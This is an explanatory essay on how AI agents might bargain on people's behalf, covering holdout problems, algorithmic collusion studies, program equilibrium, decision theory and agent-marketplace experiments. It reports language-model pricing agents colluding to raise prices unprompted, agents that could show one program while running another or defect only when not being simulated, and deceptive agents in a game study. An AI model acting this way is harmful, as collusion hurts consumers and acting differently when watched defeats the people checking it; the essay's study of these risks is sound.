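Private information does far more damage when a deal needs everyone's consent. Suppose the least each homeowner near the site would accept is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $20,000, and the developer offers each of them $15,000. This is well above the average minimum of $10,000, and each homeowner has a 75% chance of accepting. But the chance that all 10 accept is under 6%, and with 50 homeowners it is less than one in a million. Even if the developer offered $19,000 each, all 50 would accept only about 8% of the time.

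George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved a general version of this in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990). As the group grows, the chance of a voluntary agreement can fall towards zero even when the project is clearly worthwhile. AI agents can contact 50 homeowners in a second, but faster contact does not solve this problem.

Krier expects some residents to name absurd prices, so he proposes that the residents form a bargaining club. Each resident privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it price for the developer. He argues that residents would be honest, because everyone receives the same clearing price and exaggerating only risks losing the deal.

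That is true for most members but not for the one whose figure sets the price. Suppose three households would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000. The lowest common price that all three would accept is $60,000, or $180,000 in total. If the developer would pay up to $240,000, the third household can enter $75,000 instead, and each household gets $15,000 more. If the developer would pay only $150,000, the deal fails, even though the households would lose only $90,000 in total.

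Paying each household the amount it claims would let that deal go through, but all three would then have a reason to exaggerate. A majority vote would stop one household from blocking the project, but it could force someone to accept less than their loss. Each version of the club therefore lacks honesty, consent or efficiency, all of which Krier wants.

His other remedy is a self-assessed tax, an idea associated with the economist Arnold Harberger. Owners state what their property is worth and pay a percentage of that figure every year. At a 2% rate, someone who claims a $500,000 house is worth $10 million would pay $200,000 a year instead of $10,000.

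However, owners do best by stating their true values only when the tax rate equals the chance of a sale. Suppose an owner has to sell to anyone who will pay the stated price, and there is a 10% chance each year that such a buyer turns up. With a 2% tax, adding a dollar to an honest figure brings in 10 cents on average through a higher sale price and costs 2 cents in tax, so the owner exaggerates. If the tax rate is higher than the chance of a sale, owners understate their values and risk losing homes they would rather keep.

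The tax would also be hard to make voluntary. Krier describes the new institutions as ones that people could choose to join, but a homeowner who plans to hold out for an absurd price won't join one that would tax it. He also suggests that a coalition that blocks a project should compensate everyone who would have benefited, such as future tenants. That would take tenants' interests into account, but it would also change who holds the right, because residents who could once refuse the building for free would have to pay to stop it.

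### People outside the deal

Two agents can reach a deal that is good for both of their owners and bad for other people. Suppose the agents of two petrol stations agree to raise prices. If each station gains $100 a day and 100 drivers lose $3 each, the drivers lose $300 a day in total while the stations gain $200.

If the drivers' agents took part, they could pay the stations $250 to keep prices low, and each side would be $50 better off than under the price-fixing agreement. That would be efficient in Coase's sense, but the drivers would be paying for low prices they used to get through competition. A law against price-fixing protects them without any payment. Bargaining therefore works well only if the law already rules out some deals.

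Pricing programs can reach such arrangements without an explicit agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs had no prior information about the market and could not communicate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error, two programs typically earned between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought, and four earned a little over half. When the researchers forced one program in a pair to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

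Those programs needed so much practice that it was unclear whether they would collude in a real market, but language models need much less. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents built on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. The agents reached prices well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, although no one had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went, and the agents' written plans mentioned wanting to avoid price wars.

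In 2025, Kushal Agrawal, Verona Teo and colleagues studied auctions with several buyers and sellers in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and some models colluded more than others. But the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game matched prices without any private channel, so closing such channels may not be enough to prevent collusion. These are all simulations, but German petrol stations that adopted pricing software had higher margins, which suggests that the problem also occurs in real markets.

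Krier wants agents to have much the same ability. In one of his examples, the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a single non-negotiable price for accepting a factory's pollution. That could protect people who are usually too scattered to organise, but cartels work the same way. If the factory's agent also refuses to negotiate, the two sides reach the same stand-off as over the piano. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that AI could soon make it much easier for groups to coordinate and find deals that benefit all sides, but a reader of its newsletter replied that the same tools allow "highly efficient collusion".

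Agents may also differ in how well they represent their owners. Krier points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's and expects agents to become similarly cheap. He proposes vouchers to give everyone a basic agent in the meantime. But agents can use far more computing power when more is at stake, and in some marketplace trials owners with stronger models got better terms.

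An agent can also be worse because it knows less about its owner. Liang extends the model of AI clones to two groups of people who are alike except that the platform has more data about one group. The platform matches its users with people from the data-rich group more than half the time, and almost always when there are many traits. Someone who keeps their life private could therefore lose out even with the same agent as everyone else.

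If prices decide the outcome, people with more money will have more influence, even if everyone's agent is equally good. Krier would use prices for commercial matters, such as delivery routes, and equal votes for questions about a community's character. The developer's building raises both kinds of question, so somebody first has to decide which method applies, and each side will prefer the method under which it expects to win.

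### A more guarded view

Shahidi and colleagues agree with Krier that agents could make many markets work better, but they consider the overall effect on welfare an open question that needs evidence. Some of the gains they expect don't require bargaining. For example, many people choose phone contracts that don't suit their usage, and phone companies profit from the mistake. An agent that picked the right contract would end that profit.

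Agents could also make better market rules practical. Some matching systems produce stable results and give applicants no reason to lie about their preferences, but they need everyone to rank many options. Few people will rank a thousand jobs, but an agent could do it from a paragraph about what its owner likes. This relies on agents knowing their owners' preferences, but it avoids most of the problems of haggling because the agents report to a system instead of bargaining with each other.

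It is less certain how owners and sellers would share the gains. If agents reveal what their owners would pay, sellers can charge each person a different price. This allows some sales that a single price would prevent, but it can leave the buyer with very little of the benefit. Agents may therefore withhold information, which can prevent trades that would benefit both sides, the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite described. Shahidi and colleagues note that many economists expected the internet to make prices for the same product almost identical, but it largely didn't. They think sellers may respond to capable agents by making their prices harder to compare.

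Krier argues that competition will keep agents loyal if people can switch very easily, because they will quickly abandon an agent that serves someone else. Rothschild is less confident that switching will be easy. A large platform can prevent outside agents from communicating freely with businesses on the platform, which keeps customers from leaving and lets the platform take much of the gain. He prefers an open market in which anyone's agent can deal with any business, but notes that closed platforms remain popular because they protect people from fraud and other risks.

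A platform that connects the agents could take most of the gain without blocking any deals. When the driver has the right to use Ana's street, keeping the truck away creates a gain of $4. If the platform charged $3.50 to arrange the deal, the truck would still avoid the street, and the driver and 20 households would have 50 cents to share.

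## Conditional commitments and incompatible ideas of fairness

Two agents that can read each other's code may be able to cooperate without the usual means of enforcement, such as a court, a contract or the chance to retaliate later. Each can adopt a conditional commitment, a binding rule that makes its action depend on the other agent's actions or code.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose Ana and Ben each submit a short computer program to make one booking for them. Each program receives the other's source code and then either holds back or grabs. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither owner can do better by submitting a different one. A program equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, except that the moves are programs. Others had found the idea earlier, starting with Preston McAfee in 1984.

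Tennenholtz's program holds back if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise grabs. If both owners submit it, each gets 3. If only Ben submits it, his program grabs and Ana gets at most 2. Grabbing was the dominant choice in the original game because Ana's agent couldn't affect what Ben's did, but here her choice of program changes what his program does.

A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself can defect against a program that follows the same rule. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an example in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One person writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the texts differ, so the programs defect against each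 other. An extra space in one of two otherwise identical programs would have the same effect.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihaly Barasz, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues replaced comparing texts with searching for a proof. Their program holds back if it can prove that the other program will hold back, and otherwise grabs. Each program's action depends on a proof about the other's, and a result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this apparent circularity. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

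Let P be the statement that both programs hold back. If P were provable, each program would find a proof that the other holds back, so both would hold back, making P true. The programs can prove this implication from their source code. By Löb's theorem, they can then prove P, so both hold back. The spacing and wording of the code no longer matter, because the proof is about what the programs do.

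The programs must look for proof of the good outcome. If each one instead grabbed when it could prove that the other would grab, and otherwise held back, the same reasoning would lead both to grab.

### Running the other agent first

A simpler approach is for a program to simulate the other program and copy what it does, but two programs that do this would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response.

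If Ana and Ben both submit this program, each simulation may start another, but eventually a simulated program holds back without running a simulation of its own. The program that ran it copies that action, as does every program above it in the chain, so both agents hold back. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Here the earlier rounds are only simulated.

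Now suppose Ben submits this program and Ana submits one that always grabs. Ben's agent holds back with probability ε, which gives Ana 4, and otherwise copies her and grabs, which gives her 2. Her average is

4ε + 2(1 − ε) = 2 + 2ε.

She would get 3 by cooperating, so exploiting Ben leaves her worse off as long as ε is below 1/2. Grabbing only occasionally doesn't help either, because if her program grabs with probability *q*, she averages 3 − (1 − 2ε)*q*, which is below 3 for any *q* above zero.

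| ε | Average simulations per decision | Ana's payoff if she always grabs | Ben's payoff if she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 99 | 2.02 | 1.99 |
| **0.1** | 9 | 2.20 | 1.90 |
| **0.4** | 1.5 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| **0.6** | 0.7 | 3.20 | 1.40 |

A small ε protects Ben from agents that always grab, but it requires more computation. The limit of 1/2 is specific to the booking game. In Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, mutual defection gives each player 1 instead of 2, so an agent that always grabs gets less and the limit is 2/3.

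That note also proves that the simulating program and the main proof-based ones cooperate with one another, though one needs a small adjustment. This matters because Ana's and Ben's agents could come from companies that never agreed on a method. The copy-only program cooperates with none of the others.

### Can an agent see what will really run?

The behaviour of personal agents comes mostly from large neural networks, not short programs. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, argue that there is little point in showing one network's parameters to another, because processing them would take too much computing and many different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, say that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a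 large network will do.

Simulation is more practical because it only requires running the other agent. But Ana's agent would need a working copy of Ben's, including his private instructions. In the piano sale, Ana could test prices on the copy until she found the most Ben would pay.

Lin and colleagues propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary code, which a language model can read. An agent could then show the code for one booking and keep everything else private. A published rule in plain English might also work. Oesterheld points out to Filan that governments are already partly transparent in this way, since they have constitutions, laws and stated policies such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists.

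Showing a program does not prove that it is the one that will run. Ana could display a cooperative program and secretly use one that grabs. If Ben's agent detects the switch with probability *v* and grabs in response, Ana averages 4 − 2*v*, so she does better by cheating than by cooperating if *v* is below one half. The theory assumes that the displayed programs are the ones that run. Outside a tournament, someone both owners trust would have to check this.

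Simulation also fails if an agent can tell that it is being simulated. Suppose Ana's agent grabs in every real booking and in every simulation it doesn't recognise. If Ben uses ε = 0.1, her agent needs to recognise only about 45% of simulations for Ana to gain by cheating. The programs studied by Cooper and colleagues can't tell the difference, because a simulation gives them the same kind of input as a real game. A simulated booking would have to show the agent websites and messages that it can't distinguish from real ones.

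### More than two agents

When a third owner joins, the simulating program may never stop, because each program now has two others to simulate. With ε = 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 more on average, so the tenth layer contains about 357 simulations. The process is certain to stop only if ε is at least one half. With 64 agents, ε would have to be above 98%, so each program would hold back almost every time regardless of what anyone else does.

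An agent that simulates just one of the others, chosen at random, uses less computing but can punish the wrong agent. Suppose Ana's agent simulates Ben's and sees it grab. Ben's agent may have grabbed only because it had simulated Carla's agent and seen that one grab. If Ana's agent can punish only one of them, it can't determine which one to punish.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, such as one from a public source. The sequence determines how many imaginary earlier rounds each program simulates, so all the programs simulate the same history and identify the same first defector. Simulation can then support almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's copy-only programs can.

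If Carla's agent grabs only rarely, then without a shared sequence, Ana's simulation may catch it grabbing while Ben's does not. Carla can often avoid punishment when it requires Ana and Ben to act at the same time.

Even with a public sequence, the programs have to agree to use it and to simulate the same number of rounds. Misreading is also a problem in large groups. If each agent correctly judged 88% of the programs it read, and its mistakes were independent, it would judge all three others correctly 68% of the time in a group of four. In a group of 64, it would judge all 63 others correctly about three times in 10,000, so a rule that requires restraint from everyone would almost never be satisfied.

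### Experiments with language models

The 88% comes from *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). The researchers gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they also scrambled every other name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance, which is a drawback for Oesterheld's program.

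Before language models, programs gained little from reading each other's code. Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that an open tournament in 2013 let programs read their opponents' source code, but the three best entries ignored it and played at random. Oesterheld recalls that programs in another early tournament searched their opponents' code for particular words. A program written to defect could pass that check by including those words.

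Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. They played ten matches of ten rounds each, and after each match both sides could read the opponent's program and write a new one. Some agents aimed to maximise their payoff, others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could deceive. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but they exploited the cooperative agents only moderately.

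The researchers then calculated which type of agent would spread if successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

This is weak evidence for cooperation in a single meeting, because each match lasted ten rounds and the agents could also reciprocate across rounds, as they seem to have done. Their programs made most use of the opponent's code in the first match, and in the prisoner's dilemma they soon settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat. Lin and colleagues report success with programs that respond to each other's code, but tested them on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where the temptation to defect is weaker or absent.

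Glass comes closer to testing a single meeting. In his game, the first player has 60 units and either shares them equally or keeps them all. The players' strategies are short documents in plain English, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both and decides what the first player's strategy implies. Glass paired each of nine strategies with every other strategy and with itself, in both roles.

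| Strategy | Rule | How many of the 9 strategies shared with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Share only with those who would share with this strategy | 8 |
| **Generous** | Always share | 5 |
| **Selfish** | Always take | 1 |

Mirror had the highest score and Selfish the lowest. Generous came second to last, partly because some of the conditional strategies took from it. However, players gave up little by sharing in this game. Glass assumes that each extra unit matters less the more a player has, so a player gains about five times as much from being shared with as it loses by sharing. In the booking game, the gain from restraint is only twice the loss. The choice of strategies also affected the scores, because seven of the nine were conditional and Selfish could reliably exploit only one.

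When Mirror meets a copy of itself, "both share" and "both take" are equally consistent with the rule. The language model also resolved this ambiguity, by choosing sharing. If Ana's and Ben's agents each interpreted the rule for themselves, one might choose differently, and each would have a reason to read an ambiguous rule in its owner's favour.

### Two agents built on the same model

Agents that can't read each other may still know that they run on the same model. In the 1980s, Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* that rational players in identical positions should expect to make the same choice, an idea he called superrationality. If Ana's and Ben's agents are bound to choose alike, the only possible results are 3 each or 2 each, so both should hold back. Oesterheld tells Filan that copies of a computer program are quite normal, whereas it is hard to know how similar two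 people are.

Holding back can be the better choice even if the two agents might choose differently. Suppose Ana's agent assigns probability *p* to Ben's agent making the same choice as it does. If it treats its own choice as evidence about the other agent's, holding back is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), and grabbing is worth 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above 0.75.

Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is valid. Suppose Ben's agent chose yesterday, and Ana's agent has to choose today without knowing what Ben's agent did. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Nothing Ana's agent does today can change yesterday's choice, and grabbing gives Ana 1 more whatever that choice was, so the theory recommends grabbing.

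Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected outcome when the action itself is treated as evidence. Ana's agent holding back is strong evidence that Ben's did too, so the theory recommends holding back. Functional decision theory also recommends holding back, because it treats the choice as determining what a decision procedure outputs wherever it runs, including in Ben's agent yesterday.

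The dispute is partly about which facts an agent should hold fixed when it compares its options. A causal theorist holds Ben's choice fixed because it is in the past. A functional theorist objects that this imagines the same procedure giving two answers to the same question, which can't happen. The causal theorist can reply that the link between the two choices, however reliable, gives Ana's agent no way to influence Ben's. More data on how often copies agree would let us estimate *p* but would not settle the dispute.

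For personal agents, the owners' instructions are a more immediate problem. Even if two copies of a model would choose alike without instructions, Ana can tell hers to grab. If Ben's agent doesn't know this and holds back because it expects a copy to do the same, she gets 4 and he gets 1. Sharing a model therefore gives agents a reason to cooperate only if their instructions are also similar, or if the agents can see how similar they are. Oesterheld and colleagues studied agents that can see this in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023).

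A provider that sets a default for every copy doesn't need to choose between decision theories. Its decision causes all the copies to act as they do, so even a causal decision theorist would count the effects on everyone. But this works only for the provider's own agents, and only if their owners keep the default.

### Fair-minded agents that can't agree

Agents designed to support cooperation can still punish each other, as two strategies did in the game that Glass ran. Cooperation coalition takes from players who are generous to exploiters, because that generosity sustains exploiters. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from an unconditionally generous player. When the two met, each took from the other because their rules for treating unconditionally generous players conflicted.

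Program equilibrium allows many such disagreements. Tennenholtz proved that it can support any outcome the players could reach with independent choices, provided that each player gets at least what the others can't prevent them from getting. In the booking game, that minimum is 2. Ben's program could therefore demand to grab 40% of the time while Ana's always holds back, which would give Ana 2.2 and Ben 3.4. Ana would still do better by accepting. But if her program accepts only equal treatment, both programs grab and each owner gets 2.

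Jesse Clifton, who researched the problem at the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls this the equilibrium selection problem. He imagines two AI teams that each train a population of agents to behave fairly. The agents cooperate well within each population, but the teams may have taught them different ideas of fairness. When agents from the two populations meet, the result could be disastrous for both sides, even though neither team built selfish or badly behaved agents. Neither team would discover the problem by testing its own agents with each other.

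Suppose Ana and Ben share a workshop, and their agents have to agree on a timetable.

| | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timetable A** | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| **Timetable B** | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| **No agreement** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one agent insists on the largest sum and the other on the largest product, they never agree, and both owners get 0. This can happen even if neither agent favours its owner. If Ana's agent insisted on the product and Ben's on the sum, each would argue for the timetable that is worse for its own owner, and they would still fail to agree.

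There are serious arguments for both standards. Maximising the sum creates the most value, but only if the two owners' numbers are in comparable units. If we doubled all Ben's numbers, the sums would become 14 for A and 15 for B, and the agent that had insisted on A would switch to B. B would still have the higher product, by 50 to 40. Maximising the product, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, needs no common unit, but it can give up some of the total for a more even split.

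Inspection helps if only one agent adapts. If an agent sees that the other will accept only timetable B, it can agree to B, and its owner gets something instead of nothing. But if both adapt at once, they may swap standards and fail again. And if Ana's agent always gives in to a rigid standard, Ben has a reason to choose one that suits him, which recreates the contest over the piano.

Agents can also fail to agree because they have different beliefs. Clifton's example is a threat, but the same thing can happen with Ben's stubborn piano agent. Ana's agent can accept a gain of 20 or hold out for 50, but if it holds out and Ben's agent really can't give way, it gets nothing. So it should accept if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that Ben's agent is committed. Suppose Ben expects Ana's agent to put that chance at 70%, so he makes the commitment. If her agent actually puts it at 50%,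 it holds out and there is no sale. If both sides had known and used the same figure, either Ana's agent would have given in or Ben would not have made the commitment.

### Would owners adopt a common standard?

The makers could prevent these failures by building one agent together or by agreeing in advance on exactly how their separate agents will behave. Clifton doubts that they would coordinate so fully. He suggests a more modest agreement on a bargaining procedure for the highest-stakes encounters, including a shared measure of fairness and a penalty for agents that depart from it.

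They would also need a common way to form beliefs. Clifton suggests agreeing on a rule for estimating such chances from evidence that both sides can see. For the piano, that could be a record of how often agents that claimed to be committed later gave way. Averaging what the agents say they believe would not work, because Ana's agent would do better by pretending to doubt Ben's commitment.

Owners acting alone may not arrive at a common standard. Suppose each owner is equally likely to be in Ana's position or in Ben's. Two agents that use the sum average 6, two that use the product get 5, and a mixed pair fails to agree and gets 0. Suppose also that one provider's agents all use the sum and another's all use the product, and that a share *m* of each agent's meetings are with the other provider's agents. An owner whose agent uses the product averages 5(1 − *m*), and would average 6*m* by switching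 alone to the sum. Switching therefore helps the owner only if *m* is above 45%, so both standards could survive while more than 40% of negotiations failed.

Providers have a stronger incentive to change, because each can switch all its agents at once. If the provider that uses the sum adopted the product, its users would average 5 instead of 6(1 − *m*), which is an improvement if more than one meeting in six is with the other provider's agents. But each provider would rather the other one switched. Owners who know which rule favors them also have a reason to resist switching to the other. If Ana always gains most from timetables like A, she will want an agent that uses the sum, and Ben will want one that uses the product. Agreeing on a standard should be easier before anyone knows whom it will favor.

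An agent can reduce the damage without any agreement. Oesterheld suggests to Filan that when the other side cooperates on terms that favour itself, an agent could keep cooperating to some extent and punish just enough to make those terms unprofitable. Suppose Ben's agent considers timetable B fair and Ana's demands A. If Ben's agent accepts A slightly less than half the time, Ana averages just under 5, so she gains nothing by demanding A instead of agreeing to B. If her agent demands A anyway, perhaps because its makers sincerely believe the sum is the right standard of fairness, Ben still averages almost 1, whereas he would get 0 if his agent always refused.

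Owners might accept this more readily than a shared theory of fairness, because it leaves them no worse off than refusing outright and doesn't depend on what other providers do. But the agent must sometimes accept a deal it considers unfair, and an owner who sees only that deal may think the agent made a mistake.

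## Adequate outcomes and the evidence from agent marketplaces

Agents can fall well short of the best possible result and still leave people better off than before. Judging whether they do requires a definition of "better off" and evidence, most of which comes from a few experimental markets where AI agents bought and sold for real or simulated people.

### Efficient, exploitable and adequate

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes three properties of a market or institution. A share price is efficient if you can't predict which way it is wrong. A system is exploitable if someone can profit from a mistake they spot in it. House prices can be too high for years without being exploitable, because people who know this have no easy way to bet against them. A system is adequate if it captures the large, well-understood benefits available at low cost.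 It would be inadequate if, for example, a known way to save thousands of lives for ten dollars each went unused.

A system can be impossible to exploit and still be inadequate, as in the booking game, where neither owner can escape mutual grabbing alone.

Yudkowsky's standard is higher than the earlier definition of an adequate outcome, which requires only that people do better than they would without agents. Ana and Ben's outcome met that definition when their agents grabbed half the time, but Yudkowsky would call the system inadequate if the 0.5 that each owner still missed were easy to obtain.

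### Better for whom, and than what?

Let *b*ᵢ be what person *i* would get without agents and *x*ᵢ what they get with agents. A weak test of adequacy requires the total gain, the sum of *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ over everyone, to be positive. A strict test also requires that no one is worse off, meaning *x*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every person.

Suppose agents save 80 of a town's 100 people $10 a month each. The other 20, who don't use agents, lose $15 a month each because businesses stop answering the phone. The total gain is $500 a month, or $5 per person, but one person in five is worse off, and a survey of agent users would miss all of them. The winners could afford to compensate the losers, but unless they do, the outcome is adequate only for the agent users, not for the town as a whole.

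Agents can also help their users while the average person ends up worse off. In the earlier example of 100 customers and 20 plumbers, a customer with an agent sends 20 requests and a customer without one sends 2.

| Customers with agents | Chance of a reply with an agent | Chance of a reply without one | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 75% | 75% |
| **1 in 100** | over 99% | 71% | 71% |
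| **Half** | 85% | 17% | 51% |
| **All** | 64% | – | 64% |

When half the customers have agents, users do far better than non-users (85% against 17%), but the town as a whole does worse than it did before (51% against 75%). Both comparisons are correct, though only the second tests adequacy.

The choice of baseline matters just as much when everyone has an agent. A 64% chance of a reply is much better than the 17% that customers without agents had when half the town used them, but worse than the 75% everyone had at the start. Agents can seem more valuable because they have made life harder for people without them, even if they are no more useful than before.

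### People and agents in the same game

Few studies of agent markets include people doing the same task by hand. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people play a chip-trading game like the one in *Choose Your Agent*, and then had groups of AI agents play the same games. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. If Ben has a red chip that is worth 20 cents to him and 90 cents to Ana, and she trades him a green chip for it, she gains 40 cents and he gains 30.

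The researchers calculated the largest total gain possible if no player ends up with less than they started with. This benchmark combines the weak test with the strict one. The table shows the share of that gain that each kind of group achieved.

| | 2 colours | 3 colours | 4 colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| **GPT-4o** | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 42% | 42% | 37% |
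| **Program written for this game** | 74% | 80% | 73% |

Gemini's groups did better than the 0% they would have scored without trading. But they did worse than people, and the gap was clear with three or four colours. Whether Gemini's result is adequate therefore depends on whether the agents' owners would otherwise have traded for themselves. GPT-4o did about as well as people, with no statistically significant difference. The scores are group totals, so a high score doesn't show that every player gained.

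GPT-4o also traded differently from people. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models sometimes offered as many as five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have lost them money. Each group contained only one kind of player, so when one GPT-4o agent was too generous, another usually gained what it lost. An owner whose GPT-4o agent met a tougher opponent could do much worse than these averages suggest.

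### Project Deal

In December 2025, agents traded real belongings in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). The company recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting their owners.

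Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants found out which after completing a survey about all four. Its agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

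Some results were odd. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had, and another claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. But participants were broadly satisfied, most said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

The two mixed markets showed what a stronger agent was worth to its owner:

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | *p*-value |
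|---|---|---|
| **Price received per item sold** | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| **Price paid per item bought** | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| **Deals per person** | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| **Chance of selling a listed item** | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| **Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7)** | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The first three effects are statistically significant (*p* < 0.05). The price differences are large for a market where the median item cost $12. In the real market, the average person sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. Someone trading that much would have ended the week about $14 worse off if represented by Haiku instead of Opus.

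### Transfers and new value

A price difference moves money between owners without changing the total. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and in another version of the market a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The bike sold either way, so the stronger agent only moved $27 from the buyer to the seller. If everyone upgraded to Opus, the $2.68 advantage it gives sellers and the $2.45 advantage it gives buyers would almost cancel out.

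Extra deals are different, because a voluntary sale normally benefits both sides. If Opus agents found trades that nobody would otherwise have made, they created new value. But they may also have reached good deals before the Haiku agents could.

The number of deals in each market suggests that much of the advantage came from deals that other participants lost. About 35 more people had Opus in the all-Opus markets than in the mixed ones. If each upgrade had added two deals without taking any from other participants, the all-Opus markets would have had about 70 more deals each. The four markets had 782 deals in total, so a difference of 70 would require about 275 deals in the second all-Opus market, compared with 186 in the first. If both all-Opus markets had about 186, the mixed markets averaged more, at about 205. This is only a rough check, because Anthropic designed the experiment to compare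 people within the mixed markets, but it gives little reason to think that stronger agents increased total trade.

Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point fairness scale where 4 is balanced, Haiku users rated their deals 4.06 and Opus users rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This sample is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus, since at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer it for statistical significance. But owners in a real market would find the difference even harder to notice, because they would never see what another agent would have got them.

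The experiment has no human baseline, because agents did all the trading in all four markets. The employees probably did better than they would have without a market, but they might have done just as well posting their own items on a noticeboard. Anthropic was also testing its own product on its own staff, who had volunteered and were probably more comfortable with AI than most people. This choice of participants matters more for the survey answers than for the effect of the model, because the company assigned models at random in the mixed markets.

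### Magentic Marketplace

In a simulated market, researchers can calculate the best outcome and measure how close agents come to it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, asked questions, received proposals and paid for one. At the start, the agent didn't know every price or which restaurants had features such as outdoor seating.

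An order had value to a customer only if it met every requirement, and that value was twice the average price of the items in it. If a dish costs $11 on average, a suitable order is worth $22, so a customer who pays $10 for it gains $12. A customer who pays $10 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they asked for loses $10. Each market's score was the sum of these gains and losses. The score left out the businesses' profits, so a lower price raised it even though the lower price only moved money from a restaurant to its customer.

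When agents ran their own searches, those using leading commercial models beat two simple rules. One rule picked a restaurant at random from those with the right menu, and the other picked the cheapest of them. These rules were easy to beat, because neither accounted for features such as seating, and a wrong choice lowered the score by almost as much as a right one raised it. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible score. The study had no human customers, who might have checked a restaurant's website or phoned to ask about seating.

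Showing agents more search results made their choices worse. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. These customers got no advantage from their agents' ability to search widely, which is one of the main reasons to expect benefits from agents.

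One likely cause is that agents accepted early offers, choosing the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to reply 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Bansal et al. estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Each business then has a reason to spend money on faster replies, but if they all speed up equally, they will all have spent the money without gaining an advantage.

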